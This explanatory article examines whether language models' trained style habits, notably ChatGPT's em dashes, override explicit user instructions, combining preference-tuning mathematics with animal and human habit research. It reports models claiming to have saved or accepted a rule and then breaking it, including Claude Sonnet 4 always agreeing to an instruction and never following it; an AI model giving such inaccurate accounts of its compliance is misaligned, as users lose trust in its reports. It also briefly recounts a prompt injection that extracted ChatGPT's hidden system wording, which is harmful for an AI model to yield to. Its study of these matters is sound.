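# When fine-tuned stylistic habits override explicit instructions in language models

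## Style, preference tuning and instructions: the background

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Training gives each model style tendencies, which are measurable features of form, such as punctuation, layout, length, word choice or tone, that appear in its answers when nobody asks for them. Users can usually get a different style by asking for it, but sometimes the model keeps using a style after the user has forbidden it by name. One explanation is that the style is a habit in the neuroscientist's sense, an action that a familiar cue triggers even when nobody wants its result any longer. A rival explanation is that the style is a strong default, meaning what the model does when the prompt leaves the matter open, and that models occasionally fail to follow instructions, whether or not they concern style.

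### The em dash in ChatGPT

The best-known case is ChatGPT's use of the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. In the thread *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes* on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that ChatGPT kept using em dashes in academic work after being told not to. ChatGPT had repeatedly confirmed that it had understood and saved the rule, but it still used them in the same conversation. Another poster asked ChatGPT to remove or replace the em dash in a specific sentence, and the new version still had one. In a second thread, *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, a user who reminded ChatGPT every day found the dashes back "in abundance" two drafts later.

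Some people had better luck. One poster in the second thread asked for essays of 700 to 1,000 words. GPT-4o, with no special prompt, used five em dashes in one essay and eight in another. A version of ChatGPT called Monday used none in two essays, after a prompt that cast it as a student who would fail for using any. Two essays from each model is a very small sample, and the poster changed both the model and the prompt, so nobody can tell which change caused the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to take the complaints as the whole picture, especially since people seldom start a thread about an instruction that works.

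OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1*, the model's launch announcement of 12 November 2025, promised better adherence to custom instructions, the standing preferences that a user saves in ChatGPT's settings. Its example was a rule to always answer in six words. The older GPT-5 acknowledged the rule in six words, broke it with three short paragraphs about where to travel, and then followed it in the next answer. GPT-5.1 followed it throughout. GPT-5's inconsistent compliance looks a lot like the behavior in the em dash complaints, except that the rule concerned length rather than punctuation.

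Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when custom instructions forbid em dashes. heise online's *Sam Altman* quotes a second post, in which the company's Threads account confirmed the improvement if the user asks for it in custom instructions. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* reports that the same request might not work when typed into the conversation.

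Users' experience after the update was mixed. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) collected replies to Altman's post, including one from a person who had told ChatGPT to stop using em dashes and got one in the answer. Tom's Guide's *Goodbye, em-dash! ChatGPT finally lets users disable its most annoying writing habit* explained how to save the rule but advised readers to keep checking the output. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* noted that when OpenAI had ChatGPT write a public apology for ruining the em dash, the apology contained one. Neither the complaints nor Altman's post included a failure rate, so they show that the prohibition sometimes failed after the change, but not how often.

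Gizmodo also pointed out that OpenAI had not made the em dash rarer by default, but this has since changed. In *AI Tells*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, Druck (2026) compared articles by nine models with human articles on the same topics and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used far fewer em dashes than the human writers. In *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, Franzen (2026) reported the same of Anthropic's newest Opus model, but also that it used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as people do. Graphite's prompt did not tell the models to avoid any of these habits, so the study measured their default style rather than how well they follow style instructions. A model that has nearly stopped using em dashes may still keep using a newer habit when a user forbids it.

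### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "wipe the pan while it is warm", a comma might have a probability of 40%, a full stop 30% and an em dash 20%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

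Most keyboards have no key for the em dash, so typing one often takes a person extra effort. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) describes the mark as "simply another token" for a model, no harder to produce than a comma.

Small probabilities add up over a long answer, which matters when judging complaints about broken style instructions. Suppose an essay has 50 places where an em dash would fit, and the model gives it a probability of 20% at each. The essay will contain about ten. If an instruction cuts the probability to 2%, the expected number falls to one, but the chance of at least one dash is still 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, so a user who asked for none will see a violation in most essays. (This treats the 50 places as independent, which is only approximately true, since each dash becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest.) A low but steady rate of violations is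 therefore what one would expect when an instruction has greatly weakened a default, and is not enough to show a habit.

### What each stage of training does

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn the text so far into scores. Developers train the model in stages by adjusting these numbers.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. The resulting base model can continue a text in any of the styles in its training data. Freeburg (2026) points out in *The Last Fingerprint* that much of this data comes from sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, where people write in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullets and bold type. The model can therefore produce bulleted answers before any preference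 tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same method to a much smaller collection of example answers, which the model learns to imitate. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions in the style of the examples. If four in five of the examples are plain paragraphs and the rest are lists, the model will tend towards that mixture.

The next stage is preference tuning, which trains a model to make preferred outputs more likely, using comparisons or scores from people or other models. Suppose a rater compares two answers about how to clean a cast-iron pan. Both contain the same sentences in the same order, but one is a paragraph and the other is a bulleted list. The rater picks the list, perhaps because it is easier to scan. The data records only that the list won, not why the rater chose it or that the same rater would hate bullet points in a letter of condolence.

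A reward model turns many such choices into a score. It is a separate model, trained to score outputs as human raters would, and the usual method assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other:

P(list wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of the list − score of the paragraph.

If raters choose the list 70% of the time, the best fit for the gap between the two answers' scores is d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Since the answers differ only in layout, the entire gap is due to layout.

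In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so without a constraint the language model can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The algorithm maximises the average score minus β times the drift, where the drift is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

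For the cast-iron pan, the mathematics of this trade-off comes down to a short rule:

new odds of a list = old odds × e^(d/β).

Suppose the starting model writes a list 20% of the time, which is odds of one to four. With β = 1, the share of lists rises to about 37%. With β = 0.1, a weaker penalty, it rises to 99.9%, even though the raters preferred lists by only 70 to 30. These are the values at the optimum, and real training usually stops short of it, but they show how a model's default can become much stronger than the raters' preference behind it.

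Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same result without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the recorded pairs, adjusting the weights to raise the odds of the winning answer over the losing one, relative to those odds in the starting model. DPO uses β times the change in the logarithm of the odds in place of the score gap d. If the list wins 70% of the comparisons, training moves that product to about 0.85, which gives the same odds as the rule above. DPO still penalizes drift, since the starting model is part of the formula.

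Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that OpenAI's team had added more em dashes because users liked them, according to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, then said, "Now I think we have too many." Freeburg argues that raters, many of them technical and educated people, reward tidy, structured prose, and em dashes along with it. That is plausible, but the paper presents no ratings to test it. Preference tuning can also reduce em dash use. Freeburg found a handful of em dashes in the output of a base model from Meta and none in the output of its tuned version.

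In the pan example, both the reward model and the language model read the user's request along with the answer. If the request had been "explain it without bullet points", a sensible rater would have picked the paragraph, and enough comparisons like this would teach the model not to favor lists when the user rules them out. But if nearly all the requests in the data leave the layout open, the model has little chance to learn this exception, and it may favor lists even when the user has forbidden them.

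### What an instruction changes

Training changes a model's weights, which then stay fixed during a conversation, so an instruction can change only the text that the model reads. There are three kinds of instruction. A system prompt is text that the company or developer running the model places before the conversation. Custom instructions are a user's standing preferences, which the software inserts into every new conversation. A request is whatever the user types in the conversation itself.

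The model also receives wording around a user's instructions that the user mostly never sees. When OpenAI introduced custom instructions in July 2023, the developer known as swyx got ChatGPT to reveal how they worked. Willison reproduced the result in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. OpenAI was adding the user's profile to the system prompt with a note that it was "not relevant to 99% of requests", and the model was to consider, before each answer, whether the request was related to the profile. OpenAI may well have changed that wording since, but the example shows that the text around a preference can weaken it, independently of trained style.

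This also explains the confirmations that annoyed the forum users. When ChatGPT replies that it has understood and saved a rule, that reply is more generated text. The software may store the rule and insert it into later conversations, but the model's weights have not changed. The same caution applies to a model's account of its own failures. One exasperated user in the second forum thread posted an answer, containing two em dashes, in which ChatGPT blamed the style guides behind its training and wrote that it slipped into em dashes "like a damn reflex". That explanation is not evidence that habit caused the fault, because a model can produce a fluent apology without access to the cause.

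An instruction works only as far as training has made the model's probabilities respond to it. The model learned to follow instructions in fine-tuning, just as it learned the style, and the two conflict when a user forbids the style. The trained style may merely start out likely, so that a clear instruction can reduce it as far as the user needs. Or it may have become insensitive to what the user now wants, so that familiar contexts keep triggering it even though the model can read the rule and apply it. Which of these is true matters beyond punctuation, because anyone who relies on a written rule to control a model, such as a rule that an agent must leave certain files alone, needs to know whether earlier training can override it.

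## How habits and action slips are identified in animals and people

A rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects the press to deliver it. This is a goal-directed action, one chosen for its expected result, and it stops when the rat no longer wants that result. The press may instead be a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever regardless of what the food is worth to the rat. As long as the rat is hungry and the lever works, the two look the same. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) gives a human equivalent. Someone who walks into a dark room and flips the light switch may want light to read by, or may flip it just because the room is dark. If the switch breaks and the person keeps flipping it, habit is the more likely explanation.

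### Making the food worthless

The standard test for habit is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make the result of a trained action worthless and then see whether the action continues. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. By Nelson's account, the rats earned 50 rewards at one per press, then 50 more at an average of one per nine presses. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the other group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered anything, and the group that now disliked the food it had worked for pressed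 less than the other group.

It matters that the lever delivered no food, because otherwise a rat could have pressed out of habit, received a pellet that now disgusted it, and learned during the test to stop. Without food, the rat could hold back only by combining its existing knowledge that pressing brings this food and that this food is disgusting. Adams and Dickinson also ran a later test in which pressing produced food again, to check that both groups had acquired equally strong aversions.

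Adams (1982) repeated the procedure with different amounts of training. Some rats earned 100 rewards and others 500, at one per press. After 100 rewards, rats with the aversion pressed less than rats without it, as before. After 500, the two groups pressed about equally. When food was available again, every group with an aversion pressed less, including the heavily trained one. This showed that the heavily trained rats had also acquired the aversion and had kept pressing for food they disliked. The experiment is the classic evidence that overtraining, or training far beyond what is needed to learn an action, turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

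Adams's follow-up experiments suggest that repetition alone does not explain why rats become insensitive to devaluation. In one, rats made about 500 presses but earned only 100 rewards. Those trained over two days still responded to devaluation, while those trained over ten days did not. In another, some rats earned 100 rewards and others 500, with about one press in ten rewarded after the first 50 rewards. A third group pressed only as much as the 100-reward rats but received the rest of the food without pressing, while the levers were withdrawn. This group became as insensitive to devaluation as the 500-reward group.

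Whether an action becomes a habit also depends on how closely reward follows effort. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) compared rats whose rewards depended on how many times they pressed with rats whose rewards depended mainly on how much time had passed. After only two sessions, devaluation reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. Pressing faster earned the second group hardly any more food, so those rats had less reason to connect pressing with food. Nelson found that even heavily trained rats became sensitive to the food's value again when the experimenter changed the size of the reward or the rule for earning it, which suggests that habits depend on the situation staying predictable.

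Other experiments test whether an animal will stop an action that delays a reward. Dickinson and colleagues (1998) trained rats to press two levers, then delivered sugar solution automatically but delayed it whenever a rat pressed a particular one of the levers. Rats that had earned 120 rewards per lever during training learned to stop pressing that lever, but rats that had earned 360 kept pressing it.

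Some laboratories have not found that long training produces habits. In the 1980s, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several actions and rewards and found that devaluing a reward still reduced the action that earned it, even after extensive practice. Having a choice may keep an animal's attention on what each action produces, or the cues in such experiments may be too vague to trigger a particular response. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats had two levers, each with its own signal, and they pressed the lever that matched the signal just as often whether or not they had acquired an aversion to the food. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues report in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that researchers have had difficulty reproducing Adams's overtraining result with rewards that depend on the number of presses.

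Their review also identifies a weakness in the test. Researchers infer a habit when two groups show no difference, but a difference can be missing for reasons unrelated to habit, such as too few animals. An animal that is confused, or is trying things out because the lever has stopped delivering food, will also press for food it does not want.

### The slips-of-action task

In studies with people, experimenters usually devalue an outcome by telling participants that it has lost its value. The best-known procedure is the slips-of-action task, which has three phases. Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016) ran it with 28 volunteers in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*.

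In the first phase, the screen shows a closed box with an animal on the front, such as a flamingo. The volunteer opens it by pressing the left or right key. The correct key reveals a second animal, perhaps a donkey, and earns points that convert into money, while the wrong key reveals an empty box. Each of the six boxes appears 16 times, for a total of 96 trials. The volunteer can learn the whole sequence (flamingo, right key, donkey) or only the first part (flamingo, right key).

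The second phase tests whether volunteers know which key produced which outcome. Two open boxes appear, one with a donkey and one with a fish. A red cross over the fish means that it no longer earns anything, so the volunteer must press the key that used to produce the donkey.

In the last phase, all six outcomes appear for five seconds, two of them crossed out. A rapid series of closed boxes follows, each shown for one second. The volunteer should press the usual key if the box holds something valuable and do nothing if it holds a crossed-out animal. There is no feedback, for the same reason that the rats' lever delivered no food. Pressing for a crossed-out outcome counts as an action slip, a familiar action performed while intending to do something else. The usual score is the percentage of valuable trials on which the person presses minus the percentage of devalued trials on which they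 press. A person who presses on 95% of valuable trials and 5% of devalued trials scores 90, and a person who ignores the crosses scores zero.

Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, had 23 people do a version of this task with fruit in a brain scanner. Before each block, they had to pick out the two devalued fruits correctly, and anyone who failed saw the screen again. The median participant still slipped on 5 of 72 devalued trials (about 7%), with a range of 1 to 47. Yet the median score was 100% on a test after the scan of which cue, key and outcome went together, so people can evidently know the rule and still fail to apply it at speed.

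It is less clear whether these slips are habits. The participants had practiced for only 144 trials, which is hardly overtraining. They were also slower when they slipped than when they pressed for valuable fruit, which would be surprising if slips were simply fast reflexes. The slips could also be memory failures, since someone can identify the crossed-out fruits at the start of a block and forget one of them 20 trials later. In the study by Sjoerds and colleagues, people with better visual short-term memory tended to adjust better to devalued outcomes.

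The task's training phase is also flawed because every outcome is valuable, so a person can earn full points without noticing what is in the boxes. Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, designed a replacement in which outcomes matter from the start. Vans and scooters carry four kinds of ice cream. In each block, two kinds earn the player points and two lose points. The player has 600 milliseconds to press the space bar or leave it alone. Players must learn which vehicle carries which ice cream to succeed, but the correct response to each vehicle stays the same throughout training, so they can also form a direct link between vehicle and response.

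In the test, some ice creams lose their value and others gain it, which permits a fairer comparison than the older task did. Players should ignore vehicles whose ice cream has just lost its value and those whose ice cream never had any, but training gave them a tendency to press only for the first kind. Players did worse with ice creams that had lost their value than with those that never had any, and worse with ice creams that had become valuable than with those that always had been. General carelessness would affect both sides of each comparison, so the differences suggest that what players had learned affected their responses. But training players three times as much on some vehicles as on others did not make their behavior less flexible, although they reported that their responses felt more automatic.

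### Stored values, planning and repetition

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) gave the most influential account of why an action might persist after it stops serving its purpose. They used the distinction between model-based and model-free methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward. According to *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a model-based method uses an internal model of the environment to decide what to do, while a model-free method learns from experience without one, for example by storing an estimate of how much reward each action tends to bring.

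Suppose a rat stores a single number Q for pressing the lever, and updates it after every press:

new Q = old Q + 0.1 × (reward − old Q).

If each pellet is worth 1 and Q starts at zero, Q reaches 1 − 0.9^50, or about 0.995, after 50 rewarded presses. The experimenter then pairs the pellets with illness while the rat is away from the lever, which reduces their value to 0. Q stays at 0.995 because only pressing can update it, so the rat keeps pressing. A rat that plans would instead multiply the chance that a press brings a pellet (1) by the pellet's current value (0), get 0, and stop pressing.

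In Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory, the brain both plans and stores the values of actions, and it follows whichever estimate is less uncertain. Planning works better with little experience, so it dominates early. Stored values need many trials to become accurate but require little calculation, so they take over with practice. This explains Adams's overtraining result and why behavior stays goal-directed for longer when there are several actions and outcomes, since the stored values then take longer to become reliable.

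Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) removed value from habits altogether. In their model each action has a habit strength H, which moves towards 1 whenever the animal performs the action in that situation and towards 0 whenever it does something else:

new H = old H + 0.1 × (1 if performed, 0 if not − old H).

(The 0.1 is again an example.) Reward does not appear in the formula and influences habits only indirectly, by making the animal choose an action often enough for H to grow. On this view, planning and stored values both count as goal-directed, and an action that never brought reward could still become a habit through repetition. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is loosely similar, since it also involves no reward.

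Adams's follow-up experiments are hard to explain with the repetition theory. His rats that trained for only two days pressed about 500 times and remained goal-directed, and free food made others insensitive without any extra presses. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig can reply that their model has another component that sets how much weight habits get. That weight increases when actions and outcomes seem weakly connected, and free food would weaken the connection. Watson and colleagues write in their review that this component also lets the theory account for experiments in which long training fails to produce habits, but that direct evidence for the theory is lacking.

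The brain evidence is clearer in rats than in people. It centers on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Damage to its outer upper part, the dorsolateral striatum, makes overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again, while damage to the neighboring dorsomedial striatum makes goal-directed rats behave habitually. In people, Watson and colleagues' scanner study found more activity during slips in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, and more activity during goal-directed responses in the caudate, the human counterpart of the dorsomedial region. But Eryilmaz, Rodriguez-Thompson and colleagues scanned 72 people during a similar learning task and found that the upper caudate was more active when they chose habitually (*Neural determinants of human goal-directed vs. habitual action control*, 2017).

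### Does practice make people's actions habitual?

A study by Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) was for several years the main evidence that overtraining produces habits in people. Volunteers pressed keys at their own pace for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. They then pressed less for that snack if they had trained for one day, but kept pressing for it if they had trained for three.

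*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining, two of which used a task very similar to Tricomi's. Pool and colleagues (2021) ran a larger study at several sites and also found that three days of training had no more effect than one. Gera and colleagues found the same in a closer replication, in which they scanned the volunteers as Tricomi had.

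Pool and colleagues also found that about a third of the participants pressed much less for the snack they had filled up on, while the rest pressed about equally for both. They suggested that the task may create habits so effectively that one day of training is enough for most people, in which case more training would have no further effect.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a more mundane explanation. Some participants may still have wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it during the test and could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or wanted to finish the experiment sooner. Average ratings of the snack fell, but an average can fall even when many individuals' ratings hardly change. If a person still wants the snack, pressing the key for it is a goal-directed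 action.

They tested this by replacing snacks with money, so the devalued outcome now meant losing money. Of the 107 students in the main analysis, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most participants adjusted their behavior. Those who kept responding for the devalued outcome tended to be people for whom the devaluation had been less effective, and some had misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same relationship when they reanalyzed the data from Pool's and Gera's studies. They had not planned the reanalysis in advance, and a correlation is not proof that every apparent habit was a failed devaluation. Still, continued behavior is poor evidence of habit until the experimenter has checked that the outcome has lost its value for each participant.

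A similar dispute surrounds a well-known field experiment in which people who regularly ate popcorn at the cinema would eat even stale popcorn when they were there. This looks like habit, but the psychologist Jan De Houwer points out that popcorn, fresh or stale, may complete the experience of going to the cinema for these people, in which case they are getting what they want. Watson and colleagues reply in their review that this kind of explanation can't account for every case. For example, someone who means to visit a friend on a Saturday but drives to work instead has no goal that arriving at work would serve.

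Another possibility is that long practice does produce habits in people, but they can usually suppress them given a moment to think. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this by controlling how long people had to prepare a response. Participants learned a separate key for each of four symbols. Some practiced only until they had learned the keys, and others for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. People who had practiced for four days tended to press the old key when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but pressed the new one when they had longer. People with little practice did not show this pattern.

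This is some of the best evidence that practice strengthens a response in people, and it explains why the effect kept failing to appear in self-paced tasks. It does not quite show the kind of habit seen in Adams's rats, because the experimenters changed which key was correct rather than what the result was worth. The old response also disappeared when people had less than a second of extra time to prepare. Luque and colleagues (2020) found that after three days of training, but not after one, people were slower when a change in value called for a different response, so a trained response can evidently delay the right action without replacing it.

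Other researchers have used habits that people formed before the experiment. Ceceli and colleagues (2020) asked volunteers to press a key for one color and hold back for another. The volunteers found it harder to hold back when the "stop" color was green, presumably because they had learned from a lifetime of traffic lights that green means go.

Two newer methods have shown an effect of training on laboratory measures of habit. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people used a game-like phone app in their daily lives, and those who trained for longer became less sensitive to devaluation. But the more engaged users were more likely to stay goal-directed even though they trained and earned more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition alone creates habits. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that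 brings out inflexible responses within about an hour. The first version required excluding about half of the participants and a later one about 30%, and nobody has yet checked whether its results agree with other measures of habit.

### Action slips in everyday life

Psychologists have studied action slips outside the laboratory mostly by collecting examples. For a study published in 1979, James Reason had 35 volunteers keep diaries for two weeks, and they recorded 433 slips. Nelson describes one person who meant to get the car out but, passing through the back porch on the way, put on boots and a gardening jacket as if to work in the garden. Like the forum complaints about em dashes, such diaries record failures but not how often things went right.

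Donald Norman (1981) proposed that people store a familiar sequence of actions as a schema, a routine with a level of activation and a set of conditions that trigger it. An intention activates a schema for the whole task, which activates schemas for its parts. Each part runs when conditions are suitable, so a driver who means to turn left does not have to decide when to move each hand. Slips can occur when the intention is too vague, when something activates the wrong schema, or when the right schema runs at the wrong moment.

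The slip most relevant to habit is what Norman called a capture error, in which a familiar sequence of actions takes over from an intended one that shares some of its steps. William James had described a case in 1890, in which an absent-minded person goes to the bedroom to dress for dinner, takes off one garment after another, and gets into bed. Undressing is part of both routines, and going to bed is the more familiar one at that hour.

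In Reason's theory, action slips are likely where two routines diverge and a person has to check which one is under way. If the person is distracted or lost in thought at that point, the more practiced routine tends to continue. The theory therefore predicts that slips should cluster at these points and that most should replace a less familiar action with a more familiar one, as when someone drives to the old office instead of the new one. Too much attention can also cause errors. A person who stops in the middle of making tea to check how far they have got may misjudge it and skip or repeat a step.

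An action slip differs from the behavior of Adams's overtrained rats. The driver heading to the old office still has the right goal and turns around once they notice the mistake, whereas the rats kept pressing for a food they disliked, with nothing obvious to distract them. A lapse of attention could explain the wrong turn even if practice had not impaired the driver's ability to pursue goals.

### Slips without two systems

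Computer models have produced similar errors within a single network whose trained connections differ only in strength, so these errors need not come from a contest between a habit system and a goal system.

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) built a neural network model of the Stroop task, in which a person sees a color word printed in ink of another color, such as RED in green ink. People read the word easily but take longer to name the ink color because the word interferes. The network had one pathway from words to responses and another from ink colors to the same responses, both trained with the same learning rule. The word pathway developed stronger connections because it received ten times as much training, to reflect a lifetime of reading. Additional units represented the current task and boosted the relevant pathway.

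Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a unit in either pathway has the output

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = input + attention − 4.

The −4 keeps the unit's output low unless attention boosts it. When the task is to name the ink, the ink pathway gets an attention boost of 4 and the word pathway gets none. If the green ink provides an input of 2, the ink unit's output is 0.88, and a connection of strength 1.5 turns this into a push of 1.32 towards "green". The word RED provides a stronger input of 2.5 but gets no attention, so its unit's output is only 0.18, and a connection of strength 2.5 turns this into a push of 0.46 towards "red". The network responds "green", though more slowly than if there were no word. If attention to the ink falls from 4 to 1, the push towards "green" drops to 0.40, and the network responds "red". This slip happens while the instruction is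 still present, though weaker, and without a separate habit system intervening.

In the model, automaticity is also a matter of degree. MacLeod and Dunbar (1988) had taught people to call unfamiliar shapes by color names. At first, the color of a shape interfered with naming it, while the shape names had no effect on color naming. After about 20 days of practice, the interference had reversed. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland reproduced this change just by training the model's shape pathway for longer. Color naming had seemed deliberate compared with reading but automatic compared with the new skill, so whether a response seems automatic depends partly on what it competes with.

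Botvinick and Plaut (2004) extended the approach to sequences. They trained a network to make instant coffee and tea, one action at a time. At each step, the network received information about the object in view and the object in hand, along with its own internal state from the previous step, and produced the next action. Both drinks included sugar, but only coffee included cream. Just after the sugar was added, the scene was much the same for either drink, so the network had to rely on its internal state to track which one it was making.

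The trained network performed both tasks correctly. When Botvinick and Plaut added a little random noise to its internal state, it made recognizable slips, such as putting cream in the tea. These slips tended to occur where the two sequences diverged, as Reason's account would predict, and were more common when the network had made coffee more often in training. Heavier noise broke the sequences into fragments, somewhat like the behavior of some patients with brain damage. The network had no schema for making coffee that could take over from a schema for making tea.

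Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice, who had built a rival model out of explicit schemas, objected in 2006 that a network without explicit goals can handle only variations that resemble its training. A person who finds the tea already sweetened will skip the sugar without having practiced that case. The rat experiments also make it hard to do away with two systems entirely, since damage to neighboring parts of the striatum has opposite effects on behavior. The Stroop and coffee networks can explain how a familiar action intrudes when the signal for the right one is weak. But neither represents what an outcome is worth, so they can't explain why Adams's lightly trained rats stopped pressing.

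## Turning the tests for habit into tests of a language model

To test a language model for habit, an experimenter needs a counterpart for each part of the rat experiment. The cue can be a type of prompt, such as a request for an essay, and the action can be a style, such as frequent em dashes. The reward came earlier, when preference tuning favored answers in that style. To devalue the result, the experimenter tells the model that the reader doesn't want the style, then checks whether the model keeps using it.

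The table lists five signs of habit and a test for each. Each sign can have other causes, so the last column gives a result that would be evidence against habit.

| Sign of habit | Test on a model | Result that would count against habit |
|---|---|---|
| The style persists when someone declares it unwanted | Forbid the style in a new conversation and measure how far its odds fall | The odds fall as far as they do for other forbidden styles |
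| It grows more resistant with more training | Train identical copies for different lengths of time, then forbid the style | The instruction lowers the odds equally in every copy |
| The model knows the rule it breaks | Run a recognition test, which asks the model whether a text obeys the rule | The model cannot tell which texts break the rule |
| Familiar contexts trigger it | Give the same instruction in prompts that resemble the training data and in prompts that do not | The instruction works equally well in both |
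| It worsens under load | Add a second task, and do the same with other instructions | Violations do not increase, or increase just as much for other instructions |

A style that persists despite an instruction is evidence of a trained habit only if the conversation itself isn't causing it. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), telling small models not to repeat a failed tool call did not make them repeat it less, and quoting the failed call made them more likely to repeat it. An em dash in an earlier answer could similarly encourage em dashes in later ones, so each trial should start a new conversation. The experimenter also has to check that the model already had the style before the instruction. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) applies this rule to agents choosing between groups of options when the reliable group changes. It counts a return to the old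 group as perseveration, the clinical term for repeating a response that no longer works, only if the agent had first adopted that group.

The test of knowledge should ask the model to apply the rule to a text, because a model can recite a rule without following it, or the reverse. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small Llama model to leave five common ingredients out of its recipes. After training, it left out all five for about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. Yet when asked to list what it would avoid, it named fewer of the five than before training, when it had averaged 0.48. A model's agreement to comply is no better as evidence. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 always agreed to follow an instruction about how to carry out a task but never followed it.

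A model can also contradict itself within one answer. When Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They attribute such errors to accidental patterns in the training data that link a way of phrasing a question to a way of answering it. When they reworded prompts that had produced such errors, the models still went wrong, typically in tens of percent of answers. These errors resemble responses to a familiar cue. But nobody had told Haiku to stop contradicting people, so the example does not show a trained response overriding an instruction.

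It is not obvious what makes a context familiar to a model. Some of the best evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for an unwanted behavior during training so that the model will not show it when nobody asks. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) found that the behavior tends to return when a prompt produces internal activity similar to that produced by the training prompt. Similar wording explained its return less fully. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), even a negated version of the training prompt often brought the behavior back, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. A test that varies the context should therefore compare the model's internal activity across prompts where possible, since two prompts that look different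 to a person may be much the same cue to the model.

Adding load has so far produced little sign of habit. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting rule and then added another task. Compliance fell by 2 to 21%, but the type of rule made a large difference. With an added arithmetic problem, compliance with a rule about how to end the answer fell by 50 percentage points in one model. Compliance with a ban on certain words did not fall in any model, and compliance with a ban on commas fell in only one, by 11 points. These figures are rough because Mittal had only six prompts for each type of rule. Still, a ban on em dashes is much more like a ban on commas than like a rule about endings. Mittal suggests that models keep following bans because they have an opportunity to apply them at every new token.

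A decline under load could show habit only if the model's compliance with the ban on a style fell more than its compliance with other instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) summarizes research in which models followed instructions less well as the number of instructions grew, as the text got longer, or when they had to do another task at the same time.

### A strong default can look like a habit

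A style can survive an instruction because it was very likely to begin with. Suppose a model uses em dashes in 99% of essays and semicolons in 50%, and that forbidding either one divides its odds by 100. The odds that an essay has em dashes fall from 99 to 0.99, so about half of the essays still have them. The odds that an essay has semicolons fall from 1 to 0.01, so only about 1% still do. The first rate is about 50 times the second, even though the instruction worked equally well on both styles. If the em dash were a habit, the instruction would have less effect on its odds. It might divide them by only 3, for example, which would leave em dashes in 97% of essays.

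Steerability, in this sense, is the change in the odds and not the rate that remains. It is convenient to work with the logarithm of the odds, because dividing the odds by 100 then means subtracting the same amount, about 4.6, from any starting point:

log-odds with the instruction = log-odds by default + effect of the instruction.

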